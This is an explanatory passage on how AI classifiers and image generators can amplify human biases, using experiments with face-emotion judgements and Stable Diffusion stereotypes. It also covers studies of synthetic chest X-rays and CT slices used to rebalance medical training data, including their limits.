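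Researchers asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then judged more faces and saw the classifier's answer after each judgement. The share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing the classifier's rose from 50% to 56% on average and reached 61% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no rise.

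The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a three-point bias, it reproduced that bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, much as the cooking model always answered "woman".

In another experiment, researchers asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the results, although men of all races make up only 44% of US financial managers. The researchers then asked 100 participants to choose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. At first, participants chose the white man 32% of the time, about twice as often as chance. After seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures, they chose him significantly more often. Seeing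 abstract patterns instead had no such effect.

This is good evidence that generated pictures can strengthen a stereotype in the people who see them. It doesn't show that the stereotype then feeds back into image models, because the researchers didn't test whether those people went on to publish more skewed pictures or captions, or train a new image model on the results. The influence can also be helpful. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate.

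### Synthetic scans for under-represented patients

Some developers train on generated images to reduce bias. For example, a hospital with few scans from patients over 80 could generate more. This lets the developer choose the proportions of different groups in the training data instead of copying those in the original data.

In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) present ChexGen, which generates chest X-rays. They trained it on about 960,000 X-rays with written descriptions from eight public collections, then refined it on radiologists' reports from the Boston collection. Users can specify a patient's characteristics and findings in text, or mark where an abnormality should appear. Adding ChexGen's images to real ones improved models that diagnose disease, outline anatomy and locate abnormalities. Ji and colleagues also report that ChexGen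 can help detect and reduce demographic bias.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested rebalancing in detail in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, using chest CT scans instead of X-rays. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate CT slices for a given age, sex and COVID-19 status, then used it to produce 2,000 slices for each of 20 combinations. The table shows how well several classifiers detected COVID-19, both on average across ten groups defined by age and sex and for the worst group. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

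| Training data | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| All real slices mixed with balanced synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Balanced synthetic slices, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Pretraining on synthetic slices and then fine-tuning on a few real ones helped the worst-performing group most. Mixing 40,000 synthetic slices with 500 real ones made the classifier worse than training on the real ones alone. *AIM-Fair* (2025) describes a similar problem with ordinary photographs. Models trained only on balanced synthetic images were fairer but less accurate, because the images differed from real ones. Carefully limited fine-tuning avoided most of the loss in accuracy.

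Ibrahim and colleagues say their best result needed 100 times less real data, but that figure doesn't count the 62,829 other real slices they used to train the generator. Their description also suggests that some of those slices were in the test set, so leakage could account for part of the improvement.

Another comparison is less vulnerable to both problems because it used the same generator throughout. The average score was about 0.12 lower when the synthetic slices had the same age and sex mix as the real data than when they were balanced, even though the unbalanced set was larger. Generated data can therefore carry the original skew into a new classifier, and balancing the mix can reduce it.

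Balancing the number of images across groups doesn't guarantee that each image matches its requested group. A separate classifier identified the requested sex in about 85% of the synthetic slices, but the requested age group in only 33% to 37%, where guessing would give 20%. Some of those errors may be the classifier's, but the generator may also be making patients over 80 look much like the patients more common in its training data.

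Image generators can also reproduce errors in the labels of their training images. Suppose doctors missed a disease more often in older women, so many scans showing the disease were labeled "healthy". A generator trained on those scans may include signs of disease when asked for a scan of a healthy older woman. Adding thousands of these generated scans to a dataset would bring the number of older women level with other groups, but it would also repeat the labeling error. Synthetic test images would contain the same error, so developers would need real scans with independently checked diagnoses to find it.
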